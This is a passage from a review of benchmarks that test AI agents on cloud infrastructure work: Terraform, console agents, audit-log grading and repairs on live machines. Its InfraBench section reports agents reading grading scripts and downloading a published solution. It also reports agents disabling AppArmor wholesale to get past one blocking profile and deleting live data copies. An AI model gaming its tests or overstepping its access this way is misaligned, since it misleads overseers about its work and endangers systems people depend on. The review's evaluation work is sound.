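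The most common error was a parameter without a value, often the identifier of a network, subnet or login key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models assumed these resources already existed and left the values for the user to fill in. That would be sensible in a company that already has a network. A year later, Vargas and colleagues found that variables without values caused 346 of 413 failures at the plan stage. Their prompts caused part of the problem. Adding an example file to the prompt reduced the number of GPT-5.4's programs that produced a plan from 185 to 133, because the model copied the example's use of variables but gave them no defaults. Tests without a user to supply missing values understate how well agents would do with one, though an unattended agent would face the same problem.

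Finding errors by repeated deployment also carries more risk and requires more cleanup than finding them by repeated planning. Each attempt in this experiment could create real resources, and the researchers emptied the account afterwards. In a production account, fifteen rounds of trial and error would take place alongside resources that people depend on.

### Deployed but not as requested

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the final templates matched the request. For 51 randomly chosen tasks, an engineer listed the resources and settings that a correct template needed. On average across the six models, 58.8% of templates had all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required settings, and 25.2% had both. Claude 3.7 did best, with both in 16 of 51 templates (31.4%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 45%).

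So successful deployment was a poor guide to whether the user would get the right infrastructure. The error messages in the feedback loop concern only whether the template deploys, so they don't help a model fix a template that deploys but creates the wrong infrastructure. In principle, a model could clear an error by deleting the resource that caused it, and this would count as progress in the loop.

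The 25.2% may still understate the models' ability. The engineer drew on the reference templates to write the requirements, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those requirements were missing from the prompts. If many were, the models faced the same impossible task as in Jouini's naming cases.

CloudBot, a system built by Ódùnsī and colleagues, succeeded in all 30 test runs, ten for each of three programs, but this is little evidence of how well its language model writes infrastructure code. CloudBot reads a program's repository, has a small model (Llama 3.2 3B) write Terraform code for a virtual machine, deploys the result and runs the program there. Before deployment, CloudBot compared the model's code with a working file that an expert had written and repaired any differences. If differences remained, it used the expert's file instead. The researchers didn't deploy the model's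 unrepaired code.

In the paper's worked example, the repair replaced nearly everything. The model had created a new private network with no subnet, and had written a firewall rule that allowed remote login from any address. The repair removed both and used an existing subnet and security group instead. It also changed the machine image, machine size and login key.

The average similarity between generated and expert code ranged from 18% to 43%, depending on the program and on whether the measure compared wording, concepts or the resulting infrastructure. Low similarity alone doesn't make code bad, but the generated code tended to include unneeded resources, which can add to the bill, and more permissive security rules, which make the machine easier to attack. A test that counts only successful deployments doesn't detect either problem.

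### Edits to existing code

Much infrastructure work consists of changing existing code. Tarasova and colleagues at Amazon Web Services built 100 tasks of this kind from 34 codebases that use the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK). Engineers describe infrastructure in a general-purpose language, in this case Python, and CDK turns the program into a CloudFormation template. For each task, the model received the codebase, about 10 files on average, and a written instruction. It passed if the template generated from its edited code passed every unit test.

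The edit tasks only asked the model to write back a block of code that the researchers had removed from a finished project. Nothing ran on AWS, so the tests had no live resources to compare the template with and couldn't show whether an edit would update a database in place or replace it and lose its data. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can fit new code into a project, but gives almost no evidence about the risks of updates.

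SWE-InfraBench came out in June 2026, but the newest models it tested date from the first half of 2025. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks on a single attempt. Its lead may be partly due to the benchmark's design. Language models, typically Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, drafted the tasks and tests before human experts revised them, and the prompts for Claude had extra formatting.

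The researchers then gave models a second attempt with feedback. Brief feedback contained basic error messages and the number of tests passed, while detailed feedback included the full test output. In a separate experiment, some models tried again without feedback. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Model | One attempt | Two attempts, no feedback | Brief feedback | Detailed feedback | Detailed feedback and documentation |
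|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 36 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32 | – | 52 | 56 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 38 | 41 | 40 | 33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24 | 33 | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | – | 40 | 48 | 26 |

Claude 3.7 gained 30 percentage points from detailed feedback, and a second try alone would probably have added only two. Gemini gained about as much from detailed feedback as it did from trying again without any feedback.

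Some of Claude's gain may come from seeing the answers, because the output of a failed unit test often includes the expected value next to the actual one. If a test expects a queue to keep messages for four days and the model's code sets one day, the output may contain both numbers, and the model can copy the right one without understanding why it is right. Tarasova and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the improvement may overstate what to expect in real use, where nobody has a finished template to test against. The 20-point gap between brief and detailed feedback doesn't exactly measure the effect of seeing expected values, because full test output also contains legitimate clues about where the code went wrong.

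An error from AWS, by contrast, may show that a value is invalid, but not how long the user wanted to keep the messages. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured before the engineer stepped in are therefore a better guide to how much error messages can help, although these are gains in deployment, not in how well the code matches the request.

In SWE-InfraBench, retrieved documentation raised Claude 3.5's score with detailed feedback from 56% to 65%, the highest in the study, but lowered Claude 3.7's from 64% to 60% and GPT-4.1's from 48% to 26%. Nekrasov and colleagues had more consistent success with short extracts about the relevant resources. SWE-InfraBench added whole pages to a prompt that already contained the codebase and test output, which may have made the useful lines harder to find.

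### Security scans

Zhang and colleagues ran Checkov, a program that compares infrastructure code with a list of security policies, on the templates that deployed. Of the templates to which at least one policy applied, only 8.4% passed every check, although templates passed 75.3% of the individual checks on average. A template counts as insecure if it fails a single check, so low scores are almost inevitable. If each template faced nine independent checks and had a 75.3% chance of passing each one, only about 8% would pass them all.

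Vargas and colleagues ran a similar test in May 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and a model they call Claude Opus 4, though its API name suggests it was Claude Opus 4.5. The 17 tasks involved storage, encryption keys and networks. Each model wrote 510 programs from prompts that contained no security instructions, general ones, or a detailed list of the checks and the settings each one required. The researchers scanned the valid programs with Checkov and Trivy, and set Trivy to ignore minor problems.

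When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro received no security instructions, none of their programs passed Checkov, and at most five per model passed Trivy. The percentages below are for programs written with the detailed instructions.

| Model | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.4% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.4 had written valid code more often than the other two, so validity didn't predict security. Its Trivy result was also worse with the detailed instructions than with the general ones. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the more elaborate code it wrote when given the detailed instructions, such as encrypted logs with dependencies that Trivy couldn't resolve.

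The low Checkov scores don't mean that nearly all of this code was dangerous. The two most common failures were storage buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in a second region. Many sensible engineers would leave both features out of a small project, and a second copy costs money. A firewall that admits traffic from the whole internet is a far more serious fault, but it also counts as one failed check.

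Feeding the scanners' findings back to the models improved the scan results but may have broken some working code. After one revision, the share of GPT-5.4's valid programs that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but the number of valid programs fell from 435 to 355. The paper attributes similar declines for Claude and Gemini to programs that had no findings and so didn't need revision. About 35 of Claude's programs had passed both scanners, so this can account for about half of its 64 missing programs, but for only two of Gemini's 60. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the revisions made some working code invalid. If so, an agent that fixes a security finding needs to validate and plan the code again before anyone applies it.

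## Tests in live cloud web consoles

An engineer can validate a Terraform file and read its plan before applying it, but an agent in a web console works directly on live resources, with at most a confirmation page before each change. Yang and colleagues tested their console agent on only eleven Azure tasks. Two studies from 2026 used far more tasks and reported very different success rates.

### How much work people do in consoles

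*GUIOpsBench*, published in November 2026, examines two months of operation tickets from a large cloud provider that it calls Company A. Staff completed 89% of the tickets entirely in the graphical interface. The other 11% involved a command line, an API or a mixture of methods.

In one example, an engineer had to create a VM and put it behind a load balancer. The engineer checked which network the service's other machines used, chose the same one, attached the new machine and opened the monitoring page. The health check was red because the firewall rules blocked the port it needed. The engineer corrected the rules, watched the indicator turn green and closed the ticket. The job took about 15 minutes and five console pages. According to the paper, people work in the console because they can watch and interrupt each change, because dashboards condense a lot of information, and because some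 features reach the console before the API.

The 89% comes from one company over two months, and the paper doesn't give the number of tickets. It also reflects people's habits, and an agent could presumably handle many of the same tickets through an API. Preferences differ elsewhere. *Do Cloud Developers Prefer CLIs or Web Consoles?* (Coleman, Griswold and Mitchell, 2022) surveyed 60 Kubernetes developers. For creating, reading, updating and deleting resources, 80% preferred the command line, while 57% preferred a web console for monitoring. The survey recruited partly through a Kubernetes group devoted to command-line tools, which probably tilted the answers. Neither the 89% nor the survey measures what share of cloud work requires a console.

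### Four consoles, with and without page structure

GUIOpsBench has 1,363 tasks on the live consoles of AWS, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud), averaging about ten steps each. The researchers derived 624 tasks from the providers' documentation. For the other 739, software explored the consoles without a set goal, and a language model then proposed goals that could explain the clicks. Six engineers discarded about a third of these reconstructed tasks.

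Each agent received a goal and a written procedure for reaching it, so the benchmark mostly tests whether agents can carry out known steps. A task counted as solved if the final state of the resources passed a check. The paper doesn't explain how the check obtained that state. It formally defines "state" as a screenshot and the page's structure, so the check may have relied on what the console displayed.

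The researchers tested two setups. In the first, the agent saw only screenshots and had to give the pixel coordinates of each click. The second, TrajMAS, also used the DOM, the browser's internal tree of a page's buttons, fields and text. Software drew a numbered label on each clickable element, and the model picked an element by its number. TrajMAS also divided the work among four agents, with one managing the task, one choosing the next action, one carrying it out, and one comparing the page before and after.

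The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last four columns break down the TrajMAS average by provider.

| Model | Screenshots only | TrajMAS | Alibaba | AWS | Google | Volcengine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.7 | 50.1 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 34.4 | 37.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 53.3 |
| Seed 1.6 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 11.4 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 63.6 |
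| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 28.5 | 19.6 | 41.9 | 21.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.7 | 26.9 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 53.7 |
| InternVL | 3.7 | 25.0 | 7.8 | 31.8 | 11.8 | 48.5 |

Claude's rise from 2.4% to 48.9% suggests that it had often chosen the right element but clicked in the wrong place. However, the researchers introduced the labels and the division of labour together, and didn't test the labels without the division of labour. TrajMAS running on GPT-5.2 had produced the reference runs for the documentation tasks, which might favour that combination.

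No model was best on every console. GPT-5.2 solved 68% of the tasks on Alibaba Cloud and 26% on Google Cloud, so a good score with one provider is weak evidence about another. The paper suggests that scores differ between consoles because Volcengine has a simpler design and Google's pages load content dynamically, but it didn't test either explanation.

The agents rarely followed the reference route. On Alibaba Cloud, GPT-5.2 solved two thirds of the tasks, but only about 13% of its steps matched the reference run in both action type and page element.

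### Hitting the right button

Visual grounding means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to, such as the restart button for one particular machine. GUIOpsBench tested it separately on 5,033 samples and counted a click as correct only if it landed inside the target's box. GPT-5.2 did best and was correct on 19.09% of samples, followed by GPT-4o on 7.69%, and the other five models were each below 5%.

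Many of the misses were close to the target. Consoles pack small, identical controls into tables, such as the paper's example of a column with ten "Edit" icons. On targets as small as 16 by 16 pixels, the predicted click often landed in blank space or a neighbouring cell. The researchers attribute this to models compressing a large screenshot into a limited number of tokens, which loses fine detail.

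If an agent misclicks on blank space, usually nothing happens and it can try again. If it clicks the icon one row down instead, it opens the settings of a different resource and, unless it notices, will change the wrong one. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of misclick occurred.

Models also scored lower on questions about specific operations, averaging 0.45 out of 1, than on questions about navigation, where they averaged 0.68. The score compares keywords, so it penalises wordy answers. GPT-5.2 came fifth of seven on this measure even though its answers were the closest in meaning to the reference answers.

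GPT-5.2's 19.09% accuracy in the grounding test may not reflect what it could do. At that accuracy, a task that needed three clicks would succeed less than 1% of the time without retries, yet the agent solved 13.7% of tasks averaging ten steps. Either it recovered from many misses, or the clicks in those tasks were easier than the ones in the grounding test, which also drew on failed runs.

Other tests give very different results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model scored 86.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can locate interface elements in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. The model had access to a Python tool and ran at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI notes that scores are "much lower" without the tool.

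The ranking is also odd, because GPT-4o beat both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GUIOpsBench but scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro in *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%. One possible cause is the coordinate format. Some models give positions in pixels and others on a fixed scale, and a test that confuses the two will count correct clicks as misses. GUIOpsBench doesn't mention converting between them.

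Newer models are much better at this. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that three models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Longer tasks are still harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test on which it took about 40 minutes per task.

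GUIOpsBench tested none of these models. It deliberately used mid-tier ones because the top models of the time took more than 35 seconds per step. Its 13.7% result is therefore a poor guide to how well a current agent would work from screenshots. Nobody appears to have measured that on a cloud console.

### Checking the audit log

In *AliyunConsoleAgent* (June 2026), Rong, Shen and colleagues tested agents on Alibaba Cloud's console. The company wanted agents to follow the procedures in its documentation and find those that no longer matched the console. The test had 278 tasks across 12 products. The 202 "hard" tasks came from procedures that agents had often failed in production. The agents saw screenshots with numbered labels, along with text from the page's structure, and attempted each task three times.

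The researchers scored each run using ActionTrail, Alibaba Cloud's log of operations on a customer's account. For each task, experts validated a rule specifying which API events and parameters should appear in the log between the start of the task and shortly after its end.

Alibaba Cloud has published a sample log entry for a VM stopped in the console. It contains the event name `StopInstance`, the machine's identifier and region, the user's identity and the time. A rule for the task "stop this machine" could require an event with that name and identifier within the time window. The log also records whether an operation succeeded and, if not, why it failed, according to Alibaba Cloud's *ActionTrail* documentation. Events typically arrive within ten minutes, so the check has to allow for a delay.

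The provider's audit log is much stronger evidence than the agent's own report, because an agent can't produce the right log entry without making the call. The agent's report depends on how it read the screen. Artificial Analysis found that models usually reported office work as done even when they had misread a value and got the work wrong. A second model acting as judge can make similar mistakes. GUIOpsBench reports that, during its development, such judges sometimes accepted an unfinished task because the expected keywords appeared on the page.

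A log check can still pass an agent that did the wrong thing if its rule is too loose. Alibaba's sample log entries include an ordinary stop and a forced stop, which is more like cutting the power. Both have the event name `StopInstance`, so a rule that ignored the parameters would accept either. A rule that looked only for expected events would also pass an agent that stopped the right machine and then a second one. Rong and colleagues describe checks for expected events and parameters, but don't mention any for unwanted changes.

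The log is also incomplete. Alibaba Cloud's *ActionTrail:Terms* explains that deleting a database instance creates a management event, while operations on the tables inside it do not. And an accepted API call doesn't prove that the resource works. The engineer at Company A successfully created and attached a machine, but the health check then showed that it was unreachable.

An event check can fail an agent for correctly doing nothing. One task was to turn off automatic renewal for a database, but the setting was already off. An earlier version of Rong and colleagues' model left it alone and failed. The final version turned renewal on and then off again, which created the expected event. The researchers present this as a sign of better reasoning. Switching the setting on and off does make sense for testing whether a documented button works, but in a customer's account it would be better to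 leave the setting alone.

### Failures that repeat

The table shows the results, with pass@1 averaged over the three runs. The last column is the pass@3 expected if every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | Expected pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65.34% | 79.86% | 95.8% |
| AliyunConsoleAgent-32B | 63.52% | 75.18% | 95.1% |
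| GPT-5.5 | 62.08% | 76.09% | 94.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.79% | 73.38% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57.69% | 72.66% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.28% | 60.79% | 81.8% |

The researchers built AliyunConsoleAgent-32B by training Qwen3-VL-32B, a fairly small open model, first on about 160,000 recorded steps and then by trial and error in live consoles. Gemini's lead over it has a 95% interval of −1.27 to 7.39 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which is better. The trained model cost 92% less per task. Its training didn't include the documents used in the test, but it did cover Alibaba's console, so the result may not carry over to other providers.

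If Gemini's three attempts at each task were independent, it would be expected to succeed at least once on 1 − (1 − 0.6534)^3, or 95.8%, of tasks. That would leave about 12 of the 278 tasks with three failures, but 56 had three. Failures were concentrated in particular tasks, and the same is true for every other model in the table.

The paper doesn't report what share of tasks Gemini solved on all three runs (pass^3), but its other figures give a range for it. Gemini's pass@1 of 65.34% is about 545 successes in 834 runs, all on the 222 tasks it solved at least once. It must therefore have solved between 101 and 161 tasks on all three runs, which puts its pass^3 between 36% and 58%. If failures had been independent, pass^3 would have been 28%.

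Retries are less useful when failures cluster on the same tasks, because another attempt often fails too. Clustering also means that an agent's trial run on a routine job predicts its next run better than it would if runs were independent, provided the account is in a similar condition.

### Missing prerequisites

Some of the clustering would occur because some tasks are harder than others. But Rong and colleagues inspected the failed runs and found that the largest group involved missing prerequisites, such as a backup that wouldn't exist until a 24-hour cycle had passed, or a resource in the wrong state. Most of the tasks with this problem failed on all three runs.

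A second group of failures came from the interface. Dropdown menus hadn't finished loading, pop-ups from the platform's own AI assistant got in the way, and date pickers didn't work with the numbered labels. These failures were mostly intermittent, so waiting or retrying could help. The third group was the agents' own errors, such as stopping before the final confirmation, entering a wrong parameter or doing the reverse of what the task required.

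The paper doesn't give counts for the three groups, so readers can't calculate what Gemini would have scored in a perfectly prepared account. The preparation was already extensive. Before each task, Terraform templates created the resources that task was known to need. If the agent found something missing, it could pause and call a separate coding agent to create it.

In a separate experiment on VM procedures, 33.81% of runs succeeded in empty accounts. When the researchers provisioned the prerequisites, 84.39% succeeded. The paper doesn't name the model or say how many tasks this experiment included. The 278 tasks all had the extra help, so this experiment doesn't show how much it improved their results.

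Without such preparation, most of those failures would have counted against the agent. Production accounts are rarely empty, so 33.81% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Creating whatever is missing is also a worse solution in production accounts. An extra database, created so that the agent can change its settings, does little harm in a test account, but in a customer's account the missing database might mean that the agent is in the wrong region. Creating another would hide the mistake and add to the bill.

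### Why 13.7% and 65.34% are compatible

Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how much information the agents received about each page. GUIOpsBench's 13.7% is for agents that had only screenshots, whereas all the agents in the Alibaba study also had numbered labels and page text. With labels, GPT-5.2 solved 67.9% of GUIOpsBench's Alibaba Cloud tasks, close to the best models' 62% to 65% in the Alibaba study.

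Rong and colleagues also tested single steps, using 400 screenshots with labels. Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose a correct next action 95.25% of the time, and GPT-5.5 94.75%. The researchers had switched to labels because, in their own tests, models were noticeably less accurate with coordinates.

The close match on Alibaba Cloud is partly luck, because the studies differ in several ways. Nearly three quarters of Alibaba's tasks came from procedures with a record of failure, which lowers the average. On pass@3, Gemini solved 88.16% of the standard tasks and 76.73% of the hard ones. Alibaba also tested stronger models and allowed 40 interactions for each part of a procedure, while TrajMAS stopped after 20 steps when it collected the reference runs. Differences in scoring could shift the results in either direction. An agent that correctly leaves a setting alone passes a check of the final state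 but fails a check for an event, while an agent that makes a change and then reverses it can pass the event check but fail the final-state check.

### Deletion

Neither study reports separate success rates for deletion tasks. While collecting its data, GUIOpsBench put high-risk actions such as account deletion behind a second login step, so that agents could click through the pages without deleting anything. Those runs therefore provide little evidence of whether an agent would have stopped before deleting something.

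The Alibaba study included procedures for cancelling VMs. In its single-step test, the 32B model, after only the first stage of training, tended to take shortcuts when the instructions were vague, such as selecting the first item in a list. On a page for cancelling VMs, this could remove the wrong machine. A test account with only one VM would hide the error, because the first item would also be the right one. After each task, scripts, not the agents, cleaned up the accounts, deleting resources in an order that respected their dependencies.

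## Tests of repair, durability and cleanup on running machines

The console and Terraform tests mostly ended once a resource existed or a setting had changed, but in production the result has to last. Suppose a wrong network setting makes a server unreachable, and an agent logs in and restores the connection by correcting the setting with a command. On Linux, such a change often lasts only until the next restart unless the agent also edits the configuration file. Restarts are routine in the cloud (resizing a running Azure VM causes one), so the fault may return weeks later, after people have forgotten the repair.

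Other repairs last but leave cleanup unfinished. A half-removed software package may clash with a later upgrade, and an incident record that is still open may lead another engineer to investigate a problem that no longer exists.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested agents for both weaknesses. Their paper appeared in August 2026, and they have since revised it.

### Twelve tasks on a research testbed

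The 12 tasks come from public bug reports, cloud documentation, research prototypes and interviews with operators of university computing centres. Four run on physical servers ("bare metal"), seven on clusters of VMs, and one in a container, an isolated package of software that shares its host's operating system.

Most of the tasks are repairs. In one, the agent restores a server's power through a remote management interface. In another, it recovers a hung machine in a cluster running Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over several machines, or nodes. One task is to create a storage system on a group of VMs using Ceph, which keeps copies of data on many disks and machines. The task closest to a teardown is removing a dead node from a Cassandra cluster without harming the rest. Most agents did this perfectly on all three attempts.

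Gao and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a coding agent such as Claude Code with a particular model. Every configuration attempted every task three times, for 648 attempts. The agents had root access, which gives full control of a machine, and usually 30 minutes. Each attempt started in a freshly built environment with the same fault. An agent that cut off another machine during an attempt lost points and didn't get another try.

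The tasks ran on machines from CloudLab, a research testbed, and none used a cloud provider's managed services. The results therefore cover Linux machines and the software on them, but don't show whether an agent can handle a provider's permissions, quotas or network services. Gao and colleagues plan to expand the benchmark to between 40 and 60 tasks, including some on Amazon's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services. Nalin reports in *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks* that AWS has its own benchmark, which tests agents on real resources in disposable accounts.

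### Average scores and perfect attempts

The table shows eight of the 18 configurations. The mean score gives partial credit, while the other columns count only attempts that passed every check. The last column is calculated from the paper's scores for each task.

| Agent and model | Mean score | Perfect attempts | Tasks perfect at least once | Tasks perfect all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
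| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 89.2% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Cursor, Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 83.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Qoder, Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 69.4% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 80.2% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.5% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
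| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 36.1% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Partial credit, which all but two tasks give, depends on how hard each check proved to be. A check's weight is 1.1 minus the share of attempts that passed it, so weights range from 0.1 for a check that every attempt passed to 1.1 for one that none passed. An agent that passed seven of eight checks but missed the hardest could score about 53%, instead of the 87.5% it would get if all checks counted equally. Because the weights come from these 18 configurations, a different group of agents would have produced different weights and somewhat different averages. The perfect-attempt rates don't depend on the weights.

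Fable 5 finished 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, and its failures were concentrated in a few tasks, as they were in the Alibaba console test. Three of the eight imperfect attempts were on Pelican and three were on Slurm, the two tasks with cleanup checks. The other two were on the Ceph tasks.

Setting up Ceph was the hardest of the 12 tasks and the only one that consisted of creating a system. Opus 4.8 did it perfectly three times, but the median configuration earned only about 29% of the points. Yang and colleagues' command-line agent scored 100% on provisioning, but its tasks were much simpler than setting up a Ceph cluster, where the agent has to get many interdependent parts working together.

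With Claude Code as the agent, the share of perfect attempts varied widely by model, from 36.1% with Sonnet 4.6 to 77.8% with Fable 5. More expensive runs didn't reliably do better. By the paper's estimates, all 36 attempts cost about $58 with Fable 5, $15 with Grok 4.5 and $194 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a mean score of 72.1%. The study included no OpenAI models.

### Functional, durability and cleanup checks

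Gao and colleagues sorted the individual checks into three groups.

| Type of check | What it tests | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | No stale settings, leftover software or open incident remain | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

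The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and a different pair could easily have produced a very different percentage. Agents passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks on Pelican and 188 of 432 (44%) on Slurm, a scheduler that shares out a computing cluster's machines among users' jobs. In the Slurm task, the scheduler's settings had drifted from those that Puppet, a configuration tool, should have maintained. The cleanup checks tested for leftover packaging and for scheduler limits that were still wrong.

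The durability figure is also based on only 162 results, the equivalent of three checks run on all 54 attempts at a task. The three groups together have results equivalent to about 38 checks, out of 112 across the 12 tasks. The groups cover different tasks, so the table doesn't mean that 91.5% of repairs worked and 80.9% of those survived a restart.

It is also unclear how much the agents knew about the cleanup expected of them. The grading criteria were hidden, and the paper doesn't quote the instructions for Pelican or Slurm. InfraBench's dataset page, which accompanies an earlier version of the paper, includes five of the tasks but neither of these two. If the instructions didn't mention the incident record, the low score partly reflects a local rule that the agents couldn't know, as with the unstated resource names in Jouini's Terraform tests. An experienced operator might look for an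 open incident anyway. The agents are more clearly at fault for the leftover software and wrong limits, which they could have found by inspecting the machines.

There is no human baseline either, so we can't tell how often engineers would have left the same things undone in 30 minutes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a human comparison for database repair. In DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live PostgreSQL databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

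### Stopping at a visible sign of success

Pelican is software that research institutions use to share large datasets. The task recreates a real incident at a university computing centre. Operators had rebuilt a data server, and its new identity didn't match the one in the central registry, so clients couldn't get their data. The agent had to correct the trust record, restore the services that depended on it and close the incident.

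Some agents stopped once they saw that the registry listed the server as "approved". They hadn't compared the underlying keys, and the old record was still in place. Others corrected the record but made another machine unreachable, so the data still didn't arrive. The strongest attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks. They got data flowing again but left the marker for an open incident in place, and lost about half the points for it. Only one attempt, by Grok 4.5, closed the incident.

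The heavy penalty for an unclosed marker is debatable. Users would have been happy with the repair, and someone could probably close the marker by hand in a minute. But the people on call rely on such records to know what is still broken, and an agent that handles many incidents would leave more and more false alarms.

In the second Ceph task, part of the fault was hidden. The storage pool was degraded, meaning that some data had fewer copies than it should. The obvious part of the repair was to correct the CRUSH rules, which determine where Ceph puts each copy. But the fault also included a limit, stored in Ceph's configuration database, on how fast one device could recover. An agent could fix the placement rules, see the reported health improve and leave the limit in place. The next time that device had to rebuild its data, recovery would be slow, leaving the data with too few copies for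 longer.

Fifteen of the 18 configurations missed hidden settings of this kind at least once. Only Opus 5 and two of Google's smaller models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, averaged a perfect score on the task. Fable 5 had a strong overall record but missed part of the repair on one of its three attempts.

In the third example, the task was to recover data from a write-ahead log, a separate file where SQLite, a small database program, can store recent changes before copying them into the main database file. An agent that opened the database to inspect it could trigger this copying step, called a checkpoint, which discarded the pages it needed for the recovery.

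Thirteen configurations made this mistake at least once, while the other five recovered everything on all three attempts. The safe approach is to copy the files before running any tool on them, which an agent on a cloud VM could do by taking a snapshot of the disk. The mistake also matters for permissions, because an operator might reasonably let an agent run diagnostic commands without approval, assuming they change nothing.

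### The audit of agents' commands

A check of the final state can miss dangerous steps an agent took to reach a good result, so Gao and colleagues also had a language model review the agents' commands for seven kinds of risky action, such as destructive file operations and unsafe restarts. The model flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%), spread over 16 attempts.

Of these 27 commands, 22 were attempts to inspect the test itself. Most looked through the directories that held the grading scripts, but one configuration ran the grading script, and another twice downloaded a published solution. Nineteen of the 22 were on the write-ahead log task. Gao and colleagues kept these attempts in the results, so some scores on that task may be too high.

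The other five commands put the infrastructure at risk, and three of them were destructive file operations. On Cassandra tasks, agents deleted live copies of data or wiped a node so that it would rejoin the cluster. The database would fetch the data again from other nodes if they had intact copies, but an agent needs to check that before it deletes anything. Companies have reported similar deletions in production.

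The remaining two commands disabled AppArmor, a Linux security system that limits what each program may do, across the machines where the agents were installing Ceph. A single AppArmor profile was blocking the installation, and other agents dealt with only that profile. One of the two configurations that disabled AppArmor was Opus 4.8, which would look like the best agent on scores alone because it was the only one to score perfectly on all three attempts at this task. At least one of those perfect scores went to a deployment on which it had disabled AppArmor.

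The low rate of flags does not show that the other 99.84% of commands were safe. The researchers had logs for only 515 of the 648 attempts, with large gaps for some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had logs for 3 of its 36 attempts. The audit screened the commands and kept only the positive findings, so it is unclear whether the language model judged a given unflagged command safe or never reviewed it. The model may also have misjudged some of the commands it did review.

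The write-ahead log task suggests that the audit missed damage. Thirteen configurations destroyed recovery evidence there at least once, but the audit flagged only two for destructive file operations. Opening a database doesn't look destructive in a command log. To recognize the damage, the reviewer would have had to know how SQLite handles a checkpoint and that the agent hadn't yet made a copy.

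### Repairs on live Kubernetes applications

Three other benchmarks from 2026 cover faults in applications on Kubernetes, but only two let the agent change anything. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), the agent only reads a saved snapshot of alerts, logs and settings, then names the resources that caused the failure. An answer that misses any cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of named resources that were real causes. The best result was 47% at launch in May, and by late November GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

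A correct diagnosis doesn't ensure a correct repair. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a 2026 study in which between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

*SREGym* tests both diagnosis and repair on 90 live problems, each run three times. Stratus, an agent designed for this kind of work that can undo a failed fix and try again, had the best repair rate, at 78.5%. Claude Code had the best rate for getting both the diagnosis and the repair right in the same run, at 60.7%. Both agents used Sonnet 4.6, which came 16th of 18 in Gao and colleagues' study, so current models would probably do better.

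Stratus also repaired 62% of the problems that it had diagnosed wrongly. In some cases, it detected that the fault persisted and revised its diagnosis. In others, agents applied a familiar remedy for the symptom without ever finding the cause. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances to the system, Stratus's repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%.

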